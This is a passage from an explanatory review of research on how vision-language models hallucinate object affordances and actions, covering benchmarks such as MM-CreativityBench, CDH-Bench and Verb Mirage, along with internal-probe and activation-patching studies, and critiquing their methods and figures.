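People score far higher than models, but part of the gap comes from how the questions were written. To make the benchmark difficult, people drafted each question and revised it against a model until the model got it wrong. This selected for questions that models get wrong, with no similar selection for questions that people get wrong. The results therefore show that people can answer many questions that models can't, but not how often a model would be wrong about an ordinary photograph.

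Exact match also magnifies errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model, judged about 60 percent of individual options correctly, compared with 52 percent for random guessing and 90 to 93 percent for people. If its judgments were independent, it would get all five options of a typical question right only 8 percent of the time.

Precision and recall are more informative about hallucination. Average precision was 68.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 59.2 percent for OpenAI's o3, so roughly a third or more of the uses they ticked were wrong. Random guessing had a precision of 55.2 percent, and people scored about 90 percent or above. Recall was even worse, at 39.0 percent for Gemini and 35.4 percent for o3, well below the 57.8 percent of random guessing. The models evidently ticked too few options. Some models may have assumed that only one was correct, since the sample prompt does not mention that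 several may be.

Models scored much higher on questions about misleading appearances, but guessing also gives a much higher score on these, probably because many are yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on questions about time, culture and individuals, scored at chance on them. These questions test fairly directly for what Gaver called false affordances.

### Robots without human bodies

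A model that has learned about objects mostly from human activity may propose actions that require human hands, even for a robot without them. Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, tested this by varying the description of the robot. Six descriptions were of cylindrical robots half a meter tall, each with a single mechanism for scooping, pushing, picking, lifting, cutting or collecting. The seventh was of a humanoid with "the same capabilities as a human". GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the latest versions in September 2025, received a camera image and one of these descriptions, then listed the objects they identified and what the robot could do with them.

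The images contain 774 labeled instances of 100 different objects. About a third of the instances come from a real robot's camera and the rest from AI-generated material. People wrote the labels, but there is no human baseline. The main score combines true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

With the humanoid robot, Claude had an F₁ score of 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. With the other robots, Gemini did best at 0.50. F₁ treats invented and missed uses alike, so these scores do not show which kind of error the models made.

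The models mostly missed the actions the robots could perform. For the humanoid robot, they tended to list ordinary human actions, such as throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed animal, when the labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting. These are hardly hallucinations, since a robot with human capabilities can throw a ball. The scoring counted a false negative because the model had not said that the robot could push the ball. Jones and colleagues suggest that future tests have people check each proposed action instead of comparing answers with a fixed list. For the other robots, the models proposed far fewer unlisted actions but still often left out things the robot could do.

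False positives were rare except for lifting and cutting. The lifting robot had to get underneath an object, so it couldn't lift anything sitting on the ground. GPT-5 and Claude often said it could, while Gemini mostly avoided this mistake. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but all three models tended to propose cutting other things, such as a golf ball, a screwdriver and a paint pot. The researchers suspect that models don't understand materials well. But a golf ball has a plastic cover and many screwdrivers have plastic handles, so the models may instead have recognized the plastic and overlooked how thick and hard the object is. That would make the error an affordance mismatch rather than an invented property.

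Jones and colleagues describe the models as conservative, but this result depends partly on the mix of objects. The pushing robot could push 735 of the 774 instances, so the models had few chances to give false positives. The lifting robot could lift only 11 instances, all of the same object, and false positives were common. The scooping, picking and collecting robots are a better test because they could not handle about a third of the instances, and the models still seldom gave false positives for them.

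Describing the mechanism in the prompt seemed to help. The models much more often recognized that an object could be pushed when the prompt described the pushing robot than when it described the humanoid. However, the pushing robot's description contains the word "push", so it named the action to look for as well as describing the robot's body. Claude became much worse at recognizing what a robot could pick up when the robot was not humanoid, so the benefit was not universal. In a preliminary trial on the real images, adding a simple description of the task raised average scores for the non-humanoid robots by 0.03 to 0.1.

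### Actions the picture does not show

Models also make false claims about what people in pictures are doing with objects. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Verb Mirage*, call this verb hallucination. They used HICO, a set of 47,000 photographs with labels for 600 combinations of an action and an object. For a photograph of someone holding a cup, they would ask a model whether someone was holding a cup and whether someone was washing one. The cup is in the photograph, so a wrong answer to either question has to be about the action. In one of their examples, a model says that someone is kicking a ball when nobody is.

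The paper reports accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that the correct answer was yes for about a third of the questions. These figures also let readers calculate how often each model said yes to an action not in the labels.

| Model | Yes when the action is shown (%) | Yes when it is not shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 97 | 71 |
| Molmo-7B | 97 | 60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94 | 34 |
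| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 85 | 21 |

These are small open models from 2023 and 2024. LLaVA 1.5 answered 52 percent of the questions correctly, while always answering no would have scored about 66 percent. Some of the false positives may be correct answers missing from the labels, since a person can hold a cup and wash it at the same time. But missing labels alone are unlikely to explain a false positive rate of 71 percent, especially since another model's rate was 21 percent on the same photographs. Across seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, F₁ scores were lower for questions about actions (61 to 74 percent) than for questions about whether an object was present (82 to 88 percent).

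Verb hallucination differs slightly from a hallucinated affordance. If a model reports that a cup is being washed when the image doesn't show this, it has hallucinated the action, but the affordance is real because cups can be washed. Both mistakes could come from relying on what people usually do with an object. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models tended to accept common actions that were not shown and to reject rare ones that were. Tests designed so that the image conflicts with common sense examine this reliance more directly.

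The results for LLaVA 1.5 suggest that part of the problem is a low threshold for saying yes. When the researchers ranked photographs by the probability the model gave to "yes", it was better at distinguishing actions that were shown from those that weren't than CLIP, an older image-text model that they had trained on HICO. LLaVA 1.5 therefore had useful information about the action.

They tried three methods that reduce object hallucination without retraining. These made little difference, except that one lowered LLaVA 1.5's accuracy by almost ten points. Fine-tuning the model on 60,000 examples of labeled actions worked much better, raising accuracy from 52.2 to 78.5 percent on questions that named the object and from 59.2 to 77.4 percent on questions that did not. But F₁ stayed at about 62 percent on the questions without an object, which suggests that much of the gain came from answering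 "no" more often. Multiple-choice questions are a better check because a model can't improve on them that way. On these, the fine-tuned model gained four points when the question named the object and almost ten when it did not, so it does seem to have learned something about recognizing actions.

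## Tests where the model must inspect the scene before answering

A model given a single photograph can use only what that photograph shows, whereas a person who wondered whether a shower rod had rubber ends would walk over and look. MM-CreativityBench, the image benchmark of Qian and colleagues, lets models do a simple version of this. They see a picture of a room, request closer views of the objects in it, and answer when they have seen enough. The log of their requests also shows what evidence they had when they answered.

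### How the benchmark works

The benchmark has 333 test tasks, with 974 objects and 6,344 parts from the knowledge base behind *CreativityBench*. GPT-5.4 wrote each problem to fit a use chosen in advance, as a language model did for the text version. The researchers added two kinds of distractor. Some have a part that seems suited to the job but lacks a necessary property or is in the wrong state. Others are ordinary things that belong in the room. People checked every task, and reworded or discarded it if a distractor would work equally well or if the pictures could not show the decisive part. The text version had relied on a language model to check whether distractors would work equally well.

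Google's Gemini-3.1-Image-Pro generated the pictures in stages. It drew each object on a white background, then a close-up of each part to match that picture, and finally a room containing all the objects. Its instructions for the room were to include little clutter and not to show anyone solving the problem.

The model starts with the problem, a picture of the room and a list of object names. On each turn, it writes some reasoning and takes one action. Inspecting an object returns a picture of the whole object and the names of its parts. Inspecting a part returns a close-up and a short written description. To finish the task, the model must answer by naming one object and one part and explaining how to use them. In the main setting, it sees only two pictures at a time, the room and the latest view. The prompt includes instructions to compare several objects and parts, and each part description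 comes with a reminder not to settle on the first plausible option.

### One task, turn by turn

In the bathroom task, where a metal hook is denting the paint, Qwen3-VL-8B took three turns. It inspected the towel first, because a model receives the names of an object's parts only after inspecting the object. On turn 2 it requested a description of the towel's pile surface, reasoning that the soft, dense texture would spread the hook's pressure. It received a description of the surface as very plush and stretchable, but also partly blocked, slightly wet and slightly hot.

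On turn 3 the model wrote that it should explore other objects in case one made a more durable buffer. It then ruled out the shower rod as rigid without opening it, and answered with instructions to put a piece of the towel between the hook and the wall. The answer didn't mention that the towel was damp, which seems relevant because it would stay pressed against paint.

If the model had opened the rod, it would have received the names of six parts, including a compression spring, end cap housings and non-slip end pads. Inspecting the pads would have returned a description of soft, high-friction, slightly tacky rubber. The version of the model that the researchers trained examined the towel and a razor first, then opened the rod on turn 8, inspected the pads on turn 9 and answered correctly on turn 10.

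"Rigid" is a fair description of most of a shower rod. To give a better answer, the untrained model had to allow for the possibility that a mostly rigid object might have a soft part, and then check for one.

### How much of the evidence is visual

The written descriptions make this less of a vision test than it appears. A close-up can suggest that a pad is rubber but can't show that it is tacky. The paper's main text treats the written details as optional, and an appendix explains that they cover only attributes that GPT-5.4 judged could not be determined from the image. However, the evaluation prompt has slots for summaries of physical properties and of the part's state, and both summaries appear in every part inspection in the published examples. The prompt also instructs models to rely on the text over the image about whether a part is visible or blocked.

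A model that can't recognize rubber can still read that the part is rubber. Once it has opened the right part, poor vision is a weak explanation for rejecting it. Vision matters more at the start, when the model must choose what to open using only the room and the object names.

Some descriptions are also defective. In the task about a clogged sink overflow, the correct part is the plastic guard comb of a beard trimmer. Its description includes the entries "specific plastic type" and "springiness/elasticity", which name attributes without giving their values. If a model then calls the comb springy, the description doesn't support the claim.

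### Scores of untrained models

Qian and colleagues tested eight models. InternVL3.5 comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Gemma 4 from Google.

| Model | Gold-correct (%) | Entity-correct (%) | Objects inspected per task | Parts inspected per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.0 | 44.7 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 19.2 | 44.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.2 | 43.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
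| GPT-5.4 Mini | 18.3 | 40.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18.3 | 40.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5 | 35.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 15.6 | 42.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 15.0 | 34.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Every model solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.4 only tied with the small Qwen model, which the researchers take as a sign that scale alone is not enough. The ranking of the models is uncertain, though.

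The gap between Qwen3-VL-32B's 80 tasks and GPT-5.4's 64 could be due to chance, and Qian and colleagues advise against relying on the ranking. They report no human scores. All eight models predate the benchmark's release in May 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

### The right object but the wrong part

The eight models averaged an entity-correct rate of 41 percent and a gold-correct rate of 18 percent. In the sink task, Qwen3-VL-8B got the entity right but missed the gold answer. It chose the beard trimmer but proposed scraping the soft hair and soap out of the slot with the cutting head. The trimmer's guard comb has fine teeth that fit the slot and are much safer to push into it.

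Qian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the right part and that finding the object is easier, but the first claim is doubtful. When models had the right object, they chose the right part about 45 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent in the text benchmark. Each object has six or seven parts, so guessing would succeed about 15 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 had already chosen the wrong object in 188 of the 269 tasks it failed.

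Still, a model can choose the wrong object because of a mistake about a part. The towel counts as a wrong object, but Qwen3-VL-8B didn't choose the rod because it hadn't detected the pads. The two rates don't distinguish between a model that never evaluated the rod and one that evaluated it but missed its ends.

### Right answers without inspection

The logs are more informative. The published rates imply the following counts of tasks in which a model inspected the correct part before answering.

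| Model | Inspected the correct part, among right answers | Inspected the correct part, among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80 of 80 | 28 of 253 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61 of 64 | 54 of 269 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27 of 64 | 16 of 269 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 17 of 61 | 9 of 272 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 55 of 61 | 11 of 272 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30 of 55 | 5 of 278 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 49 of 52 | 19 of 281 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48 of 50 | 9 of 283 |

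GPT-5.4 had inspected the correct part in 42 percent of the tasks it got right. In the other 37, it named the part without seeing the close-up or reading the description. Some of these answers may still have been well supported, because the picture of the whole object also shows the part, and a name like "non-slip end pads" is informative. But GPT-5.4 had opened the correct object in only 51 percent of the tasks where it chose that object. In the rest, it had only the picture of the room and what it already associated with the object's name. Such an answer is right if the object is typical, but GPT-5.4 would have had little chance of noticing if, for example, the rod had lost its pads.

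GPT-5.4 may also have lost points by skipping the inspection. An answer must give the exact name of the part, which a model sees only when it opens the object. Qian and colleagues don't explain how strictly they matched names, so a sensible guess such as "rubber end caps" might have counted as a wrong part. The open models always or nearly always opened the right object before choosing it, so they wouldn't have had this problem.

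Inspection doesn't guarantee a grounded answer either. In the wrapping-paper task, the trained 8B model inspected the correct part, the lid panel of a storage bin. The panel's finish was described as smooth and wipe-clean, but the model answered that the panel was non-slip and that its smooth surface would keep the paper from shifting. The answer got full marks because the score depends only on the object and the part.

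### What the wrong answers have in common

Every model failed mostly on trials where it never inspected the correct part. These trials made up at least 80 percent of each model's failures, and 94 percent of GPT-5.4's. When a model did inspect the correct part, it chose that part between 53 percent (Qwen3-VL-8B) and 86 percent (Gemma-4-31B) of the time. These results don't fit well with the researchers' view that grounding and reasoning limit the models more than the amount of exploration does, because most failures happened before the model had the decisive evidence.

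Making models inspect everything would not necessarily solve the problem. Models tend to inspect parts they already favor, so their high success rates after inspection partly reflect good guesses made beforehand. Qwen3-VL-8B searched more widely than the other models but made the least use of what it found. In tasks where it chose the wrong object, it had already opened the correct one 75 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 probably needs to inspect more before it chooses, while Qwen3-VL-8B needs to get better at judging what it has already seen.

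Qwen3-VL-8B also wasted turns. It averaged 13.5 turns per task but inspected fewer than nine different things, and in 30 percent of tasks it returned to a part it had already seen. The smaller Qwen3-VL-4B was worse. In the wrapping-paper task, it inspected the rubber grip of a pen on turn 6 and again on turn 10, with the same result. It kept repeating inspections until it reached the 50-turn limit, then answered with the grip. GPT-5.4 rarely repeated an inspection, but it took only about four turns per task.

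### With and without pictures

Qian and colleagues tested how much the images contribute by running the tasks with no images, with only the last image, and with all the images a model had requested so far. The main scores appear to come from the last-image condition. Models generally did worst without images, and the benefit of adding them varied by model. On the project page, they call visual context necessary for the benchmark. The paper makes the weaker claim that models can't reliably solve the tasks from text alone, which is true, though models can't reliably solve them with images either.

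Models that took many turns, such as the two Qwen models and InternVL3.5-38B, often did at least as well with only the last image as with all of them. The researchers suggest that the most recent view is often enough for a model that refines its ideas over several turns. A dozen accumulated images might also be distracting. A model that sees only the latest close-up has to compare it with earlier candidates from memory or from the conversation text. If keeping the earlier images doesn't help, the models are probably making these comparisons mostly in words.

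### Two results that differ from the text benchmark

In *CreativityBench*, models did better when the distractors had uses similar to the correct object's. In the image benchmark, their scores were about the same with dissimilar or mixed distractors, but fell when all the distractors were similar.

The benchmarks also gave different results for common uses. With text, models did better on the more natural improvised uses (levels 3 to 5) than on the unusual ones (levels 1 and 2). With images, they searched for longer when the correct use was more natural but were no more accurate.

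Qian and colleagues explain both results by ambiguity. Similar distractors give a model more plausible candidates to tell apart, and several objects in the room may offer the same natural use. They add that models took about the same number of turns whether or not the distractors were similar, and infer that the problem is telling candidates apart, not searching too little. But a person faced with four plausible candidates would check more of them, so the constant number of turns could equally mean that models search too little. Their explanation also doesn't account for why similar distractors helped in text, where they create ambiguity too.

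The format of the tests may explain the difference. The main text test lists every property of every object at once, so a property that several objects share can stand out before the model has to choose. In the image test, the model discovers properties one inspection at a time, often after it is already leaning toward one object. In *CreativityBench*, when all the distractors were similar, adding more of them lowered scores at first, but scores partly recovered at nine. This fits the explanation if repetition draws attention to the relevant property. The text benchmark also had a mode in which models requested descriptions one at a time, which would be a good way to test this, but the team analyzed similarity and typicality only with all the descriptions shown.

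Human screening could also have contributed. A gold solution that relies on an unusual use is often awkward and has sensible alternatives, and the people who checked the image tasks were supposed to remove such cases. The unusual uses that remained may have been no harder than the natural ones. Screening might also help explain the result for distractors, if similar distractors helped in text mainly because they tended to appear with common uses.

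Differences between groups of image tasks could also be due to chance. If the 333 tasks divide evenly, each of the three distractor settings has about 111 tasks and each of the five levels about 67. A score of 19 percent on 67 tasks has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same tasks, and a few hard ones in a group would lower every model's score. The text trends are much more reliable because they are based on thousands of tasks per group. Giving models the 333 image tasks in written form would show whether the pictures cause the difference.

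Two small pilots are a reason to be cautious about such comparisons. In the text pilot, step-by-step prompting made GPT-4.1-mini's solutions slightly better grounded but less creative. In a matching pilot with generated pictures, a similar prompt made the solutions more creative but did not reliably improve their grounding.

### Objections to the benchmark

The most obvious objection to the benchmark is that its pictures are not photographs of real rooms. Qian and colleagues reply that such photographs would introduce poor lighting, hidden parts and missing objects, making it hard to tell why a model failed. They present the benchmark as an intermediate step, not a substitute for tests in physical environments. They also deny that the pictures reveal the answer, since a model can inspect the parts of every object and still has to work out which one matters.

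This is a good defense of using generated images to control the test, but it doesn't show that the accepted uses work. GPT-5.2 wrote a list of each object's properties, and the pictures illustrate that list. In the wrapping-paper task, the lid panel is correct partly because it has a plastic stiffener that makes it semi-rigid. A generated picture can't show whether a real lid of this kind is straight and stiff enough to guide a cut.

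Another objection is that each task accepts only one answer. The researchers grant that other solutions might work, but reply that a strict target makes models easier to compare. Their screening rules went further and required the correct part to be the only valid candidate, and the towel example suggests that it isn't always. The error labels make such cases harder to see. *CreativityBench* had a fourth group of errors for answers that would work but were worse than the gold solution, or where the choice was a matter of preference. The judge used that group relatively rarely, but the image benchmark doesn't have it, so every answer that differs from the gold solution has to count as a physical, practical or safety failure.

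Finally, the test has models inspect the bathroom by choosing from a menu, which is not how anyone inspects a real one. Qian and colleagues say they chose this design so that models wouldn't have to control a camera or separate objects into parts, and the test would measure only how well they reason from evidence. The menu also makes different models' searches easy to compare. But it removes some of the most important work in the bathroom task, because a model that selects the rod immediately learns that it has non-slip end pads. A model working from a phone camera would have to notice the pads.

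## Why models invent functions: theory, internal probes and comparisons with people

Suppose a model sees a photograph of a smooth-edged key and recommends slitting a parcel's tape with the key's serrated edge. There are four main explanations for errors like this. The model may rely on a language prior, so that it associates "key" with "serrated" whatever the picture shows. Its visual features may be too coarse to distinguish a smooth edge from a serrated one. The features may record the smooth edge, but the model may not use that information in its answer. Or the model may lack knowledge that people gain by handling keys and tape, and that text and pictures can't teach.

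These explanations can overlap, since a model with coarse visual features must get the missing detail from elsewhere, and its language prior is the obvious source.

### Language priors

Some results from affordance tests suggest that models rely on language priors. Models in AFFORDANCE20Q did much better when they had an object's name, and in MM-CreativityBench, GPT-5.4 often named the correct part without inspecting it.

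A more direct test uses images that contradict common sense. *CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair is normal, and the other shows nearly the same scene with an anomaly. The anomalies are split equally among counts (a hand with six fingers), relations (a mouse hunting a cat) and attributes (a blue banana). A model sees one image at a time and chooses among four answers, which include what the anomalous image shows and what common sense suggests.

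| Model | Correct, normal images (%) | Correct, anomalous images (%) | Errors on anomalous images that match common sense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 81.7 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 95.6 | 74.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7 | 58.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 94.3 | 53.3 | 78.6 |
| Average of all eight | 92.6 | 66.9 | 75.1 |

On average, 63 percent of the models' errors about counts and 88 percent of their errors about attributes matched common sense. If the models had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, a third would have. Attributes matter most for affordances, because what an object can do depends largely on its material and state.

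Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that a model that gets the normal image right and the anomalous one wrong is probably overriding what it sees. But a model that couldn't see the hand at all could also answer "five fingers" both times, which is right for the normal image and wrong for the anomalous one. The results show that models fall back on common sense, but not whether they detected the anomaly first. Some anomalies are also hard to see. One pair of images contrasts light foam with dense, heavy foam, and a model that calls the heavy foam light may be making a reasonable guess.

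One published transcript shows how a model's prior can be mistaken for observation. A version of Qwen3-VL-2B that writes out its reasoning before answering counted the fingers on a six-fingered hand by listing the thumb, index, middle, ring and pinky, which gives five for any hand.

The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, which produced a smaller average gap between normal and anomalous images, 16 points instead of 26. These questions are weaker evidence because "yes" is always correct for the normal image in the published examples, so a habit of agreeing would also produce a gap. Larger models did somewhat better on anomalous images. With both question formats combined, the standard Qwen3-VL models scored 36 percent at 2 billion parameters and 51 percent at 32 billion. The versions that reason in writing scored 53 and 58 percent at the same sizes.

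In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find where a picture loses its influence on a model's answer. They gave small open models a picture and a caption with a missing word. In one example, the missing word is the sport that some women are playing on a beach. The text suggests volleyball, but in the picture the men are playing volleyball and the women soccer. The researchers took captions that a model completed wrongly from the text alone and separated the cases where the picture corrected the model from those where the model kept its wrong answer. They then asked the model simple questions about each picture.

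When Google's Gemma 3 4B kept its wrong answer, it still recognized the correct activity or object 93 percent of the time. But it rejected false claims, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when the picture had corrected it. Across four models, the average difference between these two cases was 34 points for rejecting false claims and 10 points for recognizing the right answer. If the same holds for the key, a model could notice the smooth edge and still agree that the key has teeth. But the correct answer was "yes" to every recognition question and "no" to every false claim, so a habit of agreeing would raise the recognition score and lower the rejection score.

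To measure the strength of the prior, Fang and colleagues compared the probability of the model's text-only guess *g* with that of the correct word *w*, given only the caption *c*:

$$\text{prior}=\frac{p(g\mid c)}{p(g\mid c)+p(w\mid c)}.$$

In all five models tested, a stronger prior went with fewer correct completions. Even when models answered every question about the picture correctly, they chose the wrong word 4 to 9 percent of the time, so they did sometimes recognize the evidence without using it, though fairly rarely. These errors were 2 to 8 percentage points more common when the prior was 0.99 or higher, but for most of the models that difference reflects only a few cases. In some captions, a small rewording weakened the prior and changed the answer. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples show that the effect exists but not how common it is. The researchers add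 that language bias is harder to find in larger models.

The picture's influence can also fade as an answer gets longer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how much the picture *v* raised the probability of each token:

$$\Delta_i=\log p(t_i\mid v,q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-\log p(t_i\mid q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

In LLaVA 1.5, this measure of the picture's influence averaged 0.39 over the first half of a description and 0.07 over the second. An explanation of why an object would work usually comes after the object's name, when the picture may have little influence. A claim with a low value can still be correct. Once a model has written "towel", the text alone makes "soft" likely, and towels usually are soft. The measure was only slightly better than chance at identifying hallucinated objects (0.588 on a scale where guessing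 scores 0.5), and the researchers tested only older models with 7 billion parameters.

### What the visual features contain

Relying more on the picture won't help a model if its visual features don't show whether a key has teeth. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, tested what such features contain. They froze several vision models and trained a single linear layer on each to mark the regions of an object that support seven kinds of use. A linear layer can do little by itself, so it succeeds only if the features already separate those regions.

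Vision models that represented three-dimensional shape better scored higher on this test. The DINO models, which learn from images without text, organized objects into parts such as handles and rims. The features of CLIP and SigLIP, which learn by matching images with captions, mostly reflected an object's category. Vision-language models often use encoders from these two families. Adding estimates of depth and surface direction helped CLIP and SigLIP a lot but did little for DINOv2, which suggests that matching images with captions doesn't teach a model much about shape.

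In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues took DINOv3's features for a mug handle and searched other pictures for similar ones. When the pictures contained only simple rings, the handle matched rings of any material or color. When whole objects were visible, it mostly stopped matching rings that weren't part of a cup. DINOv3 learned without text, so this single example shows that an object's category can suppress information about its shape without any language. Some errors that look like language priors may therefore begin in the visual features.

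A model's features can also contain information that the model doesn't use. *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are* (Siva, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP to judge whether objects had affordances such as being movable or able to support something. CLIP represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, so the researchers checked whether each image was closer to the phrase for the affordance or the phrase for its opposite.

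| Version of CLIP | Familiar objects and affordances (%) | New kinds of object (%) | New affordances (%) | Both new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained for the task | 48.1 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 40.0 |
| Only the text side trained | 96.2 | 84.4 | 56.2 | 54.0 |

Training only CLIP's text side doubled its score on familiar objects and affordances. The vision encoder didn't change, so its features must already have contained most of the information. CLIP had failed to connect the pictures to the words correctly. But learning one affordance helped little with others.

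The score of 96 percent seems to come from only about 104 questions. The affordances also apply to whole objects, and many can be inferred from the object's category, since most carts are movable. CLIP's features could be good enough for this test without showing whether a key has teeth, so the study is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings about shape.

### Information that does not reach the answer

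Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside five open models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked whether pictures contained objects that were absent but often appear in similar scenes. To find which components affected the answer, they used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the model normally and save the output of each component.
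2. Run it again with enough random noise in the visual tokens to reduce accuracy to chance.
3. Repeat the noisy run with one component's saved output restored, and measure how far the answer shifts.

If *D* is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, the effect of component *c* is

$$E(c)=D_{\text{restored}}(c)-D_{\text{noisy}}.$$

The researchers assigned components with a larger effect on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and those with a larger effect on hallucinated answers to a "hallucination pathway". Together, the pathways had between 26 and 48 components, depending on the model.

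They then reduced the output of the hallucination components to a quarter or half of its normal strength. On 400 new questions, hallucinations fell by 40 to 76 percent, and accuracy fell by at most two points. Weakening randomly chosen components didn't reliably help, and switching off the grounding components reduced accuracy to chance. This is good evidence that the hallucination components help cause the errors. But if a model makes fewer false claims and its accuracy doesn't rise, it must be missing more objects that are there. Part of the improvement may therefore be a general shift toward answering "no".

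Liu and colleagues also conclude that missing or weak visual evidence doesn't cause hallucination. They base this on the finding that most grounding components pushed toward the correct answer when the model was right and toward the wrong one when it hallucinated. This reversal doesn't rule out weak evidence, because restoring a saved output pulls the noisy run toward the model's original answer, which was wrong in every hallucinated case. A model that had misread the picture would show the same reversal.

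Models sometimes confidently describe an image when there isn't one, which researchers call a mirage. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that don't seem to depend on the picture even when one is present. They compared each model's answers with and without the picture, and labeled an answer a mirage if it was nearly the same both ways. They labeled it not a mirage if the model said it couldn't answer without the picture. They reworded questions to get both kinds of answer about the same picture, so that the topic would not reveal the label.

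The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activations. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on only the words of the response. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| | Radiology questions (%) | College-level questions (%) | Expert medical questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, text classifier | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
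| Qwen3-VL-32B, probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, text classifier | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |

The probes always beat the text classifier, but sometimes by only one to three points. Another kind of probe used the change in activations when the team removed the picture, and it reached 96 to 97 percent on the radiology questions. But the labels also came from comparing answers with and without the picture, so this probe may have been detecting only that the model had declined to answer in one of the two runs.

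Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text and ignores the picture. In the other, it forms a false visual representation and answers as if it had seen it. For the key, this is the difference between recalling that keys have teeth and representing teeth that aren't in the photograph. Their main evidence is that probes did best on radiology questions, where the wording of the question did not make Ovis more confident in the correct answer. But many of these are yes-or-no questions, and a model that tends to answer "no" would also give the same answer with or without a scan. The team presents the distinction as a hypothesis and says testing it will require changing the activations, as Liu and colleagues did.

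### What pictures and text may not teach

People learn what objects can do partly by using them. In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that lack this experience describe places differently from people. They collected answers from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models about 40 unpublished photographs. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances: listing things one could do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and describing where one might sit.

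Many of the tasks have no single correct answer, so the researchers measured how similar the models' answers were to people's. They turned each answer into a vector and calculated

$$H=\frac{d-L}{U-L},$$

where *d* is the distance between the model's answers and people's, *L* is the typical distance between one person's answer and the average of the others', and *U* is a large distance between answers about different photographs. A score of 0 means that the model's answers are about as close to people's as people's are to each other. A score of 1 means that they might as well be about another photograph.

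Scores on the affordance tasks were 0.18 higher than the average for the other tasks. Better prompts made answers about emotions and sensations more like people's but had no detectable effect on answers about affordances. Rosenberg and colleagues also found no significant improvement on affordances in newer models, the latest of which date from 2025, although the estimated trend was toward improvement and nearly significant.

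In follow-up experiments on possible causes, they replaced the photographs with written descriptions of the layout, including distances. The average score of six models on walking and sitting rose from 0.16 to 0.22, while people who received the same descriptions scored 0.11. The researchers conclude that the visual encoder isn't the cause, since models did only slightly better when they didn't need it. But the experiment shows only that fixing the visual input isn't enough, so the encoder could still be one of several problems. Telling models they were standing at the camera's position also helped slightly.

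The researchers also looked for affordance language in two large collections of image captions. Captions rarely address the reader as "you", while WikiHow instructions almost always do. The researchers suggest that people seldom write down what is obvious to anyone with a body, so models have little chance to learn it. This is plausible for captions, but the language model inside a vision-language model also learns from many other kinds of text, which can include instructions.

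It's also unclear how much the affordance scores can show about invented functions, because they measure how closely answers resemble human ones, not whether they are correct. Model answers averaged 56 words and human answers 14. If a model lists every usable seat in a church and most people mention only the nearest chair, the model can score worse without making a mistake. The researchers found that models were not unusually wordy on the affordance tasks, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. But nobody checked whether the proposed seats would hold a person.

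Evidence also suggests that models can learn a fair amount about affordances from pictures and text. Zhang and colleagues found that when the image generator Flux processes a verb such as "hold", its internal attention often falls on the part of the object that a hand would touch. Combining this attention with DINO's information about object parts located affordances about as well as some systems trained for the task, although neither model has physical experience of handling objects. Such experience may matter more for predicting whether a handle will bear a load, which is harder than locating the handle.

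### Assigned personas

An affordance depends on the agent, so a model that understood this should suggest different uses to a chef and to a wheelchair user. Farzulla (2026), in *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, originally reported a large effect of this kind. Seven prompts, most describing a persona, produced answers about the same photographs that overlapped little. Farzulla treated the differences as a measure of how far affordances depend on context, and called one pattern in the answers a "Culinary Manifold".

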